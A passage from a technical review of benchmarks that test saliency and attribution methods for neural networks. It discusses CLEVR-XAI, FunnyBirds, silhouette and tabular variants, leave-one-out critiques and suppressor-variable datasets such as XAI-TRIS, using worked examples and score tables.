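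Squaring can raise mass accuracy without making a map more correct. Suppose the 500 pixels in the mask score 10 each and the other 9,500 score 1 each. The mass accuracy is 5,000/14,500, or 0.34. After squaring, it is 50,000/59,500, or 0.84, although the order of the pixels hasn't changed. The best version of the gradient method squared the scores once before pooling and again during it, which would raise the mass accuracy in this example to 0.998. Grad-CAM produces only one score per pixel and therefore skipped pooling, so its mass accuracy of 0.09 isn't comparable with the other figures. Its rank accuracy can be compared with the others, and is also the lowest for single objects.

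Arras and colleagues also tuned each method's settings on the same simple questions that they used to report its scores. The effects are large:

- With the usual black baseline, Integrated Gradients scored only 0.27 on both metrics. With the average colour of the training images, it reached 0.71 and 0.53.
- SmoothGrad and VarGrad did best with 300 noisy copies and very little noise. With no more than 100 copies and the stronger noise that SmoothGrad's inventors recommend, they would have lost at least 0.10 in mass accuracy, which would leave them little better than the gradient.
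- Guided Backpropagation gained about 0.10 when its special rule applied to every ReLU in the network instead of only those in the convolutional layers. For Deconvnet, the narrower rule was better by about 0.15.

The average colour is close to the grey of the background. As *AttributionLab* showed, Integrated Gradients gets a background right almost automatically if the baseline has the same colour. This helps to explain its 0.97 on the all-objects mask. Of the attribution that lands on objects, Integrated Gradients puts about 73% on the target and the gradient about 74%, so its advantage in mass accuracy seems to come from leaving the background dark. (The extra squaring may flatter the gradient in this comparison.)

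The settings were chosen using almost 40,000 questions, so luck can have had little effect on the choice. But someone explaining an ordinary network has no masks to tune on, so the table shows what each method can achieve with the right settings, not what a user should expect. Arras and colleagues then used the same settings for the complex questions and found a similar order. Measured by mass on the unique mask, LRP scored 0.82, Integrated Gradients 0.67 and Guided Backpropagation 0.65. This evidence is only partly independent, because the pictures and the network were the same.

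### Six shapes on *Where's Waldo?* pages

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, use synthetic pictures to test the metrics that researchers apply when they have no ground truth. They focus mainly on class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM. They placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Each shape had a random colour, size, angle and position. All six classes used the same set of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds did not appear in training. Four networks, two older convolutional ones and two more recent ones, reached about 99% accuracy.

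Domeniconi and colleagues treated the shape's pixels as the correct map and measured each method's agreement with it by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same pattern. They then checked which metrics gave high scores to the maps that agreed best. Average Drop, a widely used metric, did worst. It multiplies the picture by the map, so only the highlighted parts remain visible, and measures how far the class probability falls. A map that highlights everything leaves the picture unchanged and gets a perfect score. A map with 0.5 at nearly every pixel only darkens the picture, and it scored comparably to real methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

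Domeniconi and colleagues propose a replacement called ARCC, which combines three measurements:

$$\mathrm{ARCC}=\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{coherency}}+\dfrac{1}{1-\text{complexity}}+\dfrac{1}{\text{ROAD}}}.$$

Coherency is the correlation between the attribution map and a second map computed after masking the image with the first. Complexity measures how much of the image is highlighted. ROAD replaces pixels with values blended from their surroundings, and compares the loss of confidence from replacing the most important pixels with the loss from replacing the least important ones. ARCC is the harmonic mean of coherency, one minus complexity, and ROAD, so one low term reduces it sharply. With a coherency of 0.9, a complexity of 0.1 and a ROAD of 0.3, ARCC is 0.54, while the ordinary mean of the three terms is 0.7.

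ARCC agreed best with the shape masks. On FunnyBirds, a benchmark that removes parts of cartoon birds, it did about as well as ROAD alone. Unlike ROAD, ARCC responds to the size of the scores. When Domeniconi and colleagues took the eighth root of every score in one map, which makes faint areas much brighter, ROAD stayed at 0.71 and ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

Its success with the shapes may be partly due to the dataset's design, because the correct maps are small and ARCC rewards small maps. If a network classified a photograph by the whole scene, ARCC would penalise a map that correctly showed this. The same doubt applies to RefineCAM, which Domeniconi and colleagues evaluate with ARCC on ImageNet. RefineCAM multiplies a detailed map from an early layer by the coarser maps from later layers, which removes noise but also anything the later maps missed. ARCC scores improved for most combinations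 of method and network, but worsened for Guided Grad-CAM on all four networks.

### Does an accurate network use the whole object?

Both benchmarks assume that an accurate network uses the relevant object and nothing outside it. If the backgrounds are uninformative, a network with 99% accuracy must be using the shape in some way, by the same reasoning as for Zhou and colleagues' watermarks, but it may not be using the whole shape.

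*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (Baker, Garrigan and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment on almost the same task. Networks trained to tell squares from circles classified squares with sides made of small curved pieces as circles, and circles made of small corners as squares. They had learned to recognise pieces of outline, not the overall shape. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* reports a similar result. Networks recognised silhouettes of everyday objects almost as well after the researchers had scrambled the parts of the silhouettes.

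A network might therefore recognise a triangle by its corners. If the corners make up 10% of the triangle's pixels, a map that highlights only them has a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{0.1}\approx0.32$ with the full mask. A map that covers the whole triangle plus nine times as much background gets the same score. If the network uses only the corners, the first map is exactly right and the second is almost entirely wrong. The same could happen in CLEVR-XAI, where a bright reflection may be enough to identify metal.

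A network may also need pixels outside the mask. To tell an empty circle from a filled one, it has to use the pixels inside the outline. If the mask contains only the outline, a correct map will score lower for highlighting those pixels. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that their masks leave out shadows, which could reveal an object's shape. They argue that crowded scenes make it harder to recognise objects from the empty space around them.

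To check their masks, they looked separately at colour questions, which a network can answer only from the object itself. The scores hardly changed for most methods, with LRP's mass score at 0.87 instead of 0.85. They concluded that the network focuses on the target for every type of question. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because it uses the attribution maps to justify the masks that are supposed to test those maps.

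One of the network's mistakes gives more direct evidence. In a scene that also contained a small brown cylinder, the network was asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball and answered "brown". Every method gave the ball a mass accuracy of 0.0, and Arras and colleagues judge that the network had used the cylinder instead. The wrong answer also suggests that it used the cylinder, and the maps are consistent with that.

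Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022), in *Measuring CLEVRness*, give a reason to doubt that the rest of the scene is irrelevant. They trained a program to move the objects in CLEVR scenes so as to change a network's answer without changing the correct one. Their Relation Network was 93.2% accurate on ordinary scenes. When the program handled only ten questions at a time, accuracy fell to 80.5% on average, and in the worst case from 100% to 47%. With 1,000 questions at a time, it fell only to 90.5%. The answers clearly depended on positions that should have made no difference, but the program could move the target as well as its neighbours, so the result doesn't prove that the neighbours mattered.

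Scores can also change greatly with a different network. In a short work-in-progress paper, *AGOP as Explanation*, Katakam (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CLEVR-XAI images to classify whether most objects were metal or rubber, and it reached 91.5% accuracy. On the all-objects mask, the tested methods put between 0.149 and 0.169 of their attribution on the objects, compared with 0.154 for a random map. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline scored 0.151, whereas Arras and colleagues report 0.97. The masks can't show whether the methods failed or the network relied on shadows and reflections on the floor.

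Researchers now also use the two metrics on natural images. *Extremal Contours* (2025) applies both to photographs with human annotations, and *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses rank accuracy with regions marked by experts. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) warns that a method can score well on such masks by highlighting the foreground regardless of what the model does.

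Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, show how much such scores can vary between models that perform about equally well. They further trained a network that detects lung disease in chest X-rays, producing one version whose Grad-CAM maps would fall inside the areas marked by radiologists and another whose maps would fall outside them. For one condition, a partly collapsed lung, the share of maps whose brightest point lay inside the marked area was 11% for the original network, 58% for the version trained toward the marked areas and 3% for the version trained away from them. A standard measure of diagnostic performance stayed between 0.83 and 0.84. The extra training may have changed what the network used or only how its maps looked. Either way, good performance did not guarantee a map that matched the marked area.

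Researchers could check this directly by re-rendering the scene without the neighbouring objects, or without part of the target, and asking the network the same question. CLEVR-XAI deliberately leaves its test images unaltered, so it doesn't include this check.

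## Can a part's importance be measured by removing it from the scene?

If an experimenter renders a bird with and without its beak, the difference between the network's two outputs shows how much its answer depended on the beak. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) builds a benchmark on this comparison. It measures how much each part affects the network being tested, then checks whether the attribution map ranks the parts in the same order. CLEVR-XAI, by contrast, has to assume that the network uses the masked object.

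### Birds with five removable parts

The images are cartoon-like renderings of invented birds. Hesse and colleagues modelled 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings, which combine in 2,592 ways. They drew 50 of these combinations at random and made each one a class. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with random viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

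To keep incomplete birds in distribution, Hesse and colleagues removed a random number of the bird's five parts, from none to all, in half of the training images. When a bird with missing parts fit several classes, they treated all of those classes as equally correct during training.

This training also teaches the network to recognise a bird from whatever parts are left, so it may depend less on any single part than a network trained only on complete birds.

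Hesse and colleagues also tried more realistic images, with photographic backgrounds and textured parts. They report that the networks learned to ignore these distractions and that the analysis hardly changed, so they kept the simpler images. This is some reassurance about backgrounds and textures, but the more realistic birds still had five neatly separable parts. *FunnyNodules* (2025), which presents a similar synthetic dataset modelled on lung nodules, warns that its results do not transfer directly to real medical images.

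### What a map has to get right

For most attribution methods, a part's importance is the sum of the scores inside its mask, which is widened slightly to include the part's edges. A few high-scoring pixels can therefore give the beak a high total, even if the map doesn't highlight all of it. Some tests also require each part to be classed as important or unimportant, and a part is important if its total exceeds a certain percentage of the whole map's attribution.

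| Test | What it checks | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled synthetic data check | The important parts include a set that is enough to identify the class | Completeness |
| Preservation check | The answer stays the same when only the important parts remain | Completeness |
| Deletion check | The answer changes when the important parts are removed | Completeness |
| Distractibility | Parts and background objects with almost no effect do not count as important | Completeness |
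| Single deletion | The map ranks the parts by how much their removal lowers the class score | Correctness |
| Target sensitivity | Maps for two different classes highlight the parts that belong to each class | Contrastivity |

A map that marked everything as important would pass the first three tests, so Hesse and colleagues average those three scores and then average the result with distractibility. They choose the percentage that best balances the two. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the same benchmark and tries percentages from 1% to 50%. *ConEx* (2026) also evaluates its new method this way.

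A high completeness score doesn't prove that a map reflects the network. A program that found the bird and highlighted all of it would pass the first three tests. It would also do well on distractibility if most of the unimportant parts were background objects.

Another weakness of the distractibility test is that it treats an item as unimportant if removing it lowers the class score by less than 5%, even though raw class scores have no natural zero. Adding 100 to the score of every class would leave the network's probabilities unchanged, but a fall from 10 to 7 would become a fall from 110 to 107, reducing a 30% drop to less than 3%.

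Target sensitivity would detect the bird-finding program. For each test bird, Hesse and colleagues pick two other classes that each share two parts with it. One class might have the same beak and wings, and the other the same tail and feet. The beak and wings should score higher in the first class's map than in the second's, and the reverse should hold for the tail and feet. A program that produces the same map for every class scores zero. They use only images where removing the parts confirms that the network links them to the expected classes.

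### The single-deletion score

Let $I_p(x_n)$ be the importance that the map gives to part $p$ in image $x_n$, $f$ the network's score for the bird's class, and $x_n^{-p}$ the same scene rendered without that part. The single-deletion score over $N$ images is

$$\mathrm{SD}=\frac12+\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho\Big(\big(I_p(x_n)\big)_p,\ \big(f(x_n)-f(x_n^{-p})\big)_p\Big).$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The formula rescales the average correlation to between 0 and 1, so a random order scores 0.5 on average.

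Suppose removing the beak causes the largest drop, followed by the wings, tail, eyes and feet, but the map's ranking swaps the wings and the tail.

| Part | Rank by true drop | Rank in the map | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wings | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Tail | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Eyes | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Feet | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With five parts, the correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times2}{5\,(5^2-1)}=0.9,$$

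and the single-deletion score is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times0.9=0.95$.

Ranks ignore the size of the drops, so a good map can score poorly. Suppose that removing the beak lowers the class score by 10, while removing the wings, tail, eyes or feet lowers it by 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 or 0.01, respectively. A map that ranks the beak first but reverses the order of the other four has a correlation of 0 and a score of 0.5. A random order would do as well on average, even though this map correctly ranks the only part with a large effect.

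A method that ignores the network doesn't always score 0.5. For example, a map with the same value at every pixel ranks the parts by size, so its score depends on whether larger parts tend to affect the network's output more.

### Twenty-four combinations of network and method

Hesse and colleagues tested six general methods on VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They also tested two methods designed for transformers and four networks with built-in explanations, which makes 24 combinations. The table shows five of the six general methods. RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times and gives high scores to the pixels that were visible when the class score was high. The overall score is the average of completeness, correctness and contrastivity.

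| Method | Overall, VGG16 | Overall, ResNet-50 | Overall, transformer | Correctness, VGG16 | Correctness, ResNet-50 | Correctness, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
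| Gradient × Input | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

LIME, the sixth method, scores only about 0.3 overall. Hesse and colleagues treat its output as a yes-or-no map that can't rank the parts, so it gets zero for correctness and contrastivity. Its completeness is similar to that of Integrated Gradients.

Integrated Gradients has the best overall average of the general methods because of its lead in completeness and contrastivity. On correctness alone, it averages 0.64 over the three networks, behind RISE at 0.69 and Grad-CAM at 0.67. Someone who mainly wants to know which part mattered most would therefore choose RISE or Grad-CAM over Integrated Gradients.

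The ranking of methods also changes with the network. Grad-CAM scores well above RISE on VGG16 but well below it on the transformer. Retraining a network changed the overall scores by at most 0.04 in the cases that Hesse and colleagues checked, so chance is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. The 0.01 gap between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients on VGG16 is too small to rank one above the other.

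Hesse and colleagues call correctness a weakness of all the methods. The highest correctness score, 0.79 for RISE on the transformer, corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.58, and Gradient × Input on the same network is practically at chance. However, correctness is the highest of RISE's three scores on the transformer, and the three dimensions are hard to compare because they have different chance levels. Some of the errors may involve parts whose drops are nearly equal, as in the beak example.

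BagNet has the best overall score, 0.90. This network classifies small patches of the image separately and adds up the evidence. Hesse and colleagues suggest that this structure suits attribution maps, which also give each region its own number. If so, part of BagNet's high score comes from the network being easier to explain than the others, rather than from a better explanation method.

### A programming error and the case of ProtoPNet

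ProtoPNet explains its answers by matching patches of the test image with patches from training images, called prototypes. Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 such matches and found that only 510 of the patches showed a bird part that also appeared in the prototype. About 26% of the patches touched no part, and 18.5% contained four or five parts. A patch that covers almost the whole bird will share a part with nearly any prototype, so some of the 510 matches may not be very informative.

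ProtoPNet also had by far the worst correctness among the methods that could be scored, at 0.24. This corresponds to an average correlation of −0.52, much worse than a random order. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, traced the low score to an error in the published code. When they corrected the error, the score rose to 0.75, higher than any general method's score on ResNet-50, the network this ProtoPNet is based on.

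Opłatek and colleagues also object to how the benchmark turns ProtoPNet's output into a map. The benchmark fills a rectangle around each match with a single value, although ProtoPNet produces a more detailed similarity map. In one of their examples, the rectangle covers almost the whole bird and gives the eyes an importance of 333, while the similarity map gives them 0. Using the similarity maps raised correctness further, to 0.83, but lowered scores on the three completeness tests that reward marking many parts. ProtoPNet's results thus depended heavily on the code and on the conversion into a map. Overly large rectangles may also have affected the count of 510 matching patches, which is a separate measurement.

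### Silhouettes, outlines and tables

In 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the idea to three other kinds of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes and dropped three classes that differed only in colour, leaving 47. They converted each silhouette into a time series by following its outline and recording each point's distance from the centre. To find a part's importance, they remove the part from the picture, repeat the conversion and measure the change in the model's output.

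The centre point stays fixed when a part is removed, which keeps the distances comparable. But removing a tail changes the length of the outline, so the points after the tail move to different positions in the series. The measured drop may include the effect of this shift on the model.

The tabular data have three features, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lower a feature by one step, rather than removing it, and record the change in the output.

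They tested nine methods, counting two variants of T-SHAP, a version of SHAP for time series. LORE, which they used only on tabular data, learns decision rules from artificial examples similar to the input. "Similarity" in the table is 1 when a map distributes importance exactly as the measured effects do. "AUC" is close to the probability that an important position scores higher than a randomly chosen one, so 0.5 is chance.

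| Method | Silhouettes, similarity | Silhouettes, AUC | Time series, similarity | Time series, AUC | Tables, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | 0.709 | – |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.646 | 0.560 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | – | – | 0.980 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | – | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | – | – | 0.642 |
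| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | – | 0.386 | 0.490 | – |
| T-SHAP, sliding window | – | – | 0.424 | 0.490 | – |
| LORE | – | – | – | – | 0.784 |

For silhouettes, LIME has the lowest similarity but the highest AUC. It also has the best Kullback–Leibler divergence, at 1.22 (lower is better). Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that the patches used by LIME and KernelSHAP separate the bird from the background almost automatically. Both methods can therefore find the bird without ranking its parts correctly.

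The maps may be right about the parts despite their low similarity scores on silhouettes, because the benchmark gives every pixel of a part the same true importance. Suppose only the wings matter and they cover 1,000 pixels, so each pixel's true share is 0.001. A map that spreads all its attribution evenly over 100 of those pixels has a similarity of 0.1. Adding up the scores, as FunnyBirds does, would correctly show that the map puts all its attribution on the wings.

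KernelSHAP's similarity on time series was near zero because it treated each of up to 1,251 points as a separate feature, while the true importance belongs to whole stretches of the outline. RISE hides longer stretches at once and did best on this data by all three measures. The model was fairly weak, with an F1 score of 0.63, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because the drops reflect what the model does, whether its predictions are right or wrong.

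### When either of two parts would do

Deleting one feature at a time can miss a feature that matters when another can take its place, as in the deletion tests on photographs. If a model outputs the larger of two inputs, $\max(x_1,x_2)$, and both are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, so both get an importance of 0. The Shapley value averages over both orders of adding the inputs. It gives each input 0.5 because the first one added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing.

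This problem is probably common in FunnyBirds, because its 50 classes use only a small fraction of the 2,592 possible combinations. For any bird, 21 other combinations differ from it in exactly one part. There is about a 67% chance that none of the other 49 classes is among them. So for roughly two thirds of the classes, the remaining four parts still identify the bird, whichever part is removed, and an ideal network would classify it with the same confidence. The raw class score may still fall if the network adds up evidence from all the parts. Single deletion can therefore produce a ranking, but that ranking may be a poor guide to which parts the decision needed.

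Redundancy also makes the completeness tests conflict. Suppose that either the beak or the tail is enough for the network, and that nothing else matters. A map that marks both fails the distractibility test, because removing either one alone has no effect. A map that marks only one fails the deletion check, because the other is still there. A map that marks neither fails the preservation check. No map can pass all three tests, even for a network this simple.

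Hesse and colleagues reply that the only complete account of a network is the network itself, which is too complex for people to understand, so an explanation has to simplify. Their test assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, though they acknowledge that real networks generally don't work this way. They also consider it too early to evaluate explanations of combinations, because attribution maps give each feature its own number. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024), which applies single deletion to photographs, they add that there is no one correct level of simplification.

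This is a reasonable defence of single deletion as one possible simplification. It doesn't show that a method giving 0.5 to each input is wrong, because the Shapley value also gives each feature a single number while taking combinations into account. Exact Shapley values could be calculated for FunnyBirds, because five parts have only 32 combinations and the 500 test images would need 16,000 renderings. All would be in distribution, since the training images had any number of parts missing.

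### Removal is itself an attribution method

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, object more generally that the drop in output when a feature is removed is itself an attribution score, known as leave-one-out. A test that uses this score as ground truth measures how closely other methods agree with leave-one-out, and it favours methods that work in a similar way.

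Ju and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Leave-one-out deletes a word and records the change in output. Marg replaces the word with likely alternatives, and HEDGE replaces the other words with meaningless filler. Ju and colleagues evaluated all three methods with the same measure but changed the text in three ways. Higher scores are better, and a different method scored highest for each way of changing the text.

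| Method | Test deletes important words | Test replaces important words | Test covers unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

In each case, the method that scores best is the one that alters the text most like the test does. *Back to the Baseline* confirmed a related problem with more than 15 methods: the results of deletion tests depend on the replacement value.

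The tabular results of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues show the same effect. Lowering a feature by 0.01 and recording the change is almost exactly how one would estimate a gradient, so the gradient's score of 0.980 is unsurprising. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP compare the input with a baseline of zero, and they score between 0.60 and 0.64. A shortage of samples is very unlikely to explain KernelSHAP's lower score, because it had 25 and three features have only eight combinations. It probably scored lower because it measures the effect of replacing features with zero rather than lowering them slightly.

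The difference can be large. In this dataset, the correct label is "yes" if

$$0.5\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\big)+0.25\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\big)+0.125\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\big)>0.6.$$

For the input (1, 0.2, 0.2), the sum is about 0.616. Lowering $x_1$ by one step reduces it by only 0.00006, because the sine curve is flat at its peak, while lowering $x_2$ by one step reduces it by 0.0037. If the network has learned this rule, the benchmark assigns $x_1$ almost no importance. Yet setting $x_1$ to 0 would reduce the sum to 0.116 and change the answer to "no". Miró-Nicolau and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method needs no baseline, but using a small step also means choosing a definition of importance.

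*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) measured how closely the target importance scores in FunnyBirds match the effect of removing each part. The size of the change in class score when a part is removed had a rank correlation with the target of 0.757 for ResNet-50, 1.000 for VGG16 and 0.983 for the transformer. The lower figure for ResNet-50 may come from parts whose removal raised the class score, since the size of a change ignores its direction. RISE reached only 0.115, 0.452 and 0.576 on the same networks. A method that removes the parts itself would therefore get an almost perfect correctness score on VGG16 and the transformer by repeating the test.

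He then judged the methods by two other ways of hiding a part, which fill it in from the surrounding pixels or cover it with background texture. A simple removal effect now had an average correlation of only 0.324, compared with 0.302 for RISE and 0.406 for *DECAF*, his own method. These fillings are less natural than a new rendering, so the networks may have reacted partly to the altered pixels. Still, even the directly measured effect of one kind of removal poorly predicted the effect of another.

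Hesse and colleagues justify removal by arguing that explanations should approximate a model's causal structure, which interventions are a recognised way to estimate. This answers part of the objection, because the drop in output after removing a beak is a fact about the network, whether or not an attribution method also uses removal. Correctly predicting the order of the drops is useful evidence for a gradient map, because the map is made without removing anything and a beak cannot be removed so cleanly from an ordinary photograph. The same score would be much weaker evidence for a method that had removed the parts itself.

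The objection is stronger when the benchmark ranks methods that define importance differently. A low score may then reflect either a poor estimate or a different definition, as with *XAI-Units*. Scoring every method against both the single drops and the exact Shapley values from the 32 renderings would help distinguish these causes.

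## Is a feature important if it only helps the model cancel noise?

Suppose a blood marker would reveal a disease perfectly if its normal level were the same in men and women. The disease is equally common in both, so sex alone doesn't help predict who is ill, but a model can improve its diagnoses by using sex to subtract the right normal level from the marker. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to show how a suppressor variable, here sex, can mislead a clinician. If an attribution method gives sex a high score, the clinician may conclude that sex is linked to the disease, although the score correctly describes the model. Sex is important under the model ground truth but not under the data ground truth, so benchmark builders have to choose between them before they can count false positives.

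### A perfect model that needs an uninformative feature

The simplest case has two features. Let the label $z$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $d$ be normally distributed noise that is independent of the label and has the same variance, 1. The features are $x_1=z+d$ and $x_2=d$. A model that subtracts the second from the first recovers the label exactly:

$$x_1-x_2=(z+d)-d=z.$$

The correlation with the label is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. A model using only the sign of $x_1$ would be right 84% of the time, and a model using only $x_2$ could do no better than chance. Yet the perfect model needs $x_2$. If a broken sensor always reported 0 for $x_2$, the model's accuracy would fall from 100% to 84%.

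A patient with $z=1$ and $d=-1.5$ has $x_1=-0.5$ and $x_2=-1.5$. On its own, $x_1$ points to the wrong class, and the model gets the right answer only because it subtracts $x_2$. The table shows the scores that five methods would give.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley value, missing feature inferred from the other | 0.27 | 0.73 |
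| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

Permutation importance shuffles one feature among the patients and measures how much the model's mean squared error rises. Pattern scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output, or how much the two rise and fall together across the data. Only Pattern gives $x_2$ a score of zero. The other four scores are all correct descriptions of the model, and two of those methods give $x_2$ most of the credit for this patient.

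*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a more general case, where the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. LIME, SHAP, the deletion test and counterfactual explanations (which look for the smallest change that would flip the answer) also give the suppressor a non-zero score. Pattern gives it zero, and so does FIRM, which measures how much the model's average output varies with a feature. Wilming and colleagues attribute these zero scores to the use of statistics from the training data, but using such statistics can't be enough, because the Shapley value in the table uses them too.

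If the noise in the two features has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the weights of the best linear model have the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

With $c=0.8$, $s_1=3$ and $s_2=1$, the ratio is −2.4. The suppressor's weight is then more than twice the informative feature's in magnitude, and Wilming and colleagues warn that people may think the suppressor is twice as important. The ratio depends partly on the units, since measuring $x_2$ in units ten times as large would multiply its weight by ten without changing any prediction. Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation removes this effect. The suppressor's scaled weight is then only 0.76 times the informative feature's in magnitude, and in this model it can never be the larger of the two.

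### Small images with a distractor in one corner

Wilming and colleagues built their 2021 benchmark from images of 8 × 8 pixels. The label affects one blob in the upper left corner and another in the lower left. A distractor unrelated to the label affects the upper left and upper right corners. The upper right corner therefore contains no information about the label, but a model can use it to cancel the distractor in the upper left. All pixels also contain correlated random noise.

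The researchers made 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset. At the highest strength, the classifiers were almost perfect. The researchers counted a pixel as important only if the label affects it.

One metric, the AUROC, is the same kind of measure as the AUC for the bird silhouettes, with chance at 0.5. The other sets a threshold that at least 90% of the unimportant pixels fall below, and measures the share of pixels above it that are important. It hardly penalises a map for missing some important pixels, because the classifier may not use all of them.

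LIME and permutation importance levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.6, while SHAP and LRP did moderately well. Pattern and FIRM came close to a perfect score, as did PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend Pattern to neural networks. On one dataset, permutation importance and LRP gave much higher scores to the upper right corner, which contains only the distractor, than to the lower left, which contains only the signal.

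Pattern's success follows almost directly from the benchmark's definition of a correct map. A pixel counts as important if it is associated with the label, and Pattern measures its association with the output of a classifier that nearly always agrees with the label. A program that calculated each pixel's covariance with the label, without using the classifier, should do about as well. The removal tests on cartoon birds had the same problem. Wilming and colleagues noticed that PatternNet's maps for single images closely matched its average map and barely resembled the images they were meant to explain. They suspect that the statistics of the training data dominate these maps.

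### Tetrominoes on three kinds of background

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to neural networks and images of 64 × 64 pixels. The planted features are T- or L-shaped tetrominoes, the four-square pieces from Tetris. Each dataset has 40,000 images and one of four tasks.

| Task | How the classes differ |
|---|---|
| Linear | One class has a T near the top left, the other an L near the bottom right |
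| Multiplicative | The same, but the shape multiplies the background values instead of being added to them |
| Moving shapes | One class has a T, the other an L, at any position and turned by any multiple of 90° |
| XOR | Every image has both shapes, each added or subtracted; the class depends on whether the signs match |

The background is independent noise in every pixel, blurred noise, or a photograph from ImageNet. Blurring makes neighbouring pixels similar, so pixels beside the shape provide information about the noise under the shape. A model can use these pixels as suppressors. Clark and colleagues point out that most earlier benchmarks left out such correlations between the object and its background.

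The accuracy figures suggest that the models did cancel the noise. On the linear task, logistic regression reached 89.7% accuracy with independent noise when the shape had a weight of 0.03 in the mixture. With blurred noise it reached 100%, even though the shape's weight was lower, at 0.02.

Clark and colleagues used mass accuracy, the metric from CLEVR-XAI, and the earth mover's distance, which treats the attribution as a pile of earth and measures how far it would have to move to match the correct map:

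$$\text{score}=1-\frac{\text{average distance moved}}{\text{longest distance in the image}}.$$

The longest distance is about 89 pixels, so a map whose attribution has to move 9 pixels on average scores 0.9. Even a uniform map scores roughly 0.7 if the shape is near the middle, so a score means little without a comparison. Clark and colleagues therefore added four maps that ignore the model: two edge filters (Sobel and Laplace), random values and the image itself.

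Clark and colleagues tested sixteen attribution methods on logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. With blurred background noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly all of them on the moving shapes and on XOR. No method was best overall, and networks with similar accuracy could produce attribution maps of very different quality. Most methods did worse with blurred noise than with independent noise, which the researchers attribute to suppressors.

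That comparison is flawed because Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength of the shapes separately for each background to make the tasks solvable. For the moving shapes, where mass accuracy fell most clearly, the shape's weight was 0.575 with independent noise but 0.375 with blurred noise. The fainter shape may explain part of the fall. XOR is the only task in which the weight was the same for both backgrounds, at 0.1.

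The Laplace filter succeeds because it takes the difference between each pixel and its neighbours, which cancels smooth noise in the same way as $x_1-x_2$ and leaves the sharp edges of the shape. A network that performed the same subtraction would depend on pixels just outside the shape, so a map that correctly marked those pixels would lose points for false positives. Researchers could check how often this happens for logistic regression, whose weights are known, by measuring the attribution on background pixels that the model uses.

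### Should a high score imply a link with the label?

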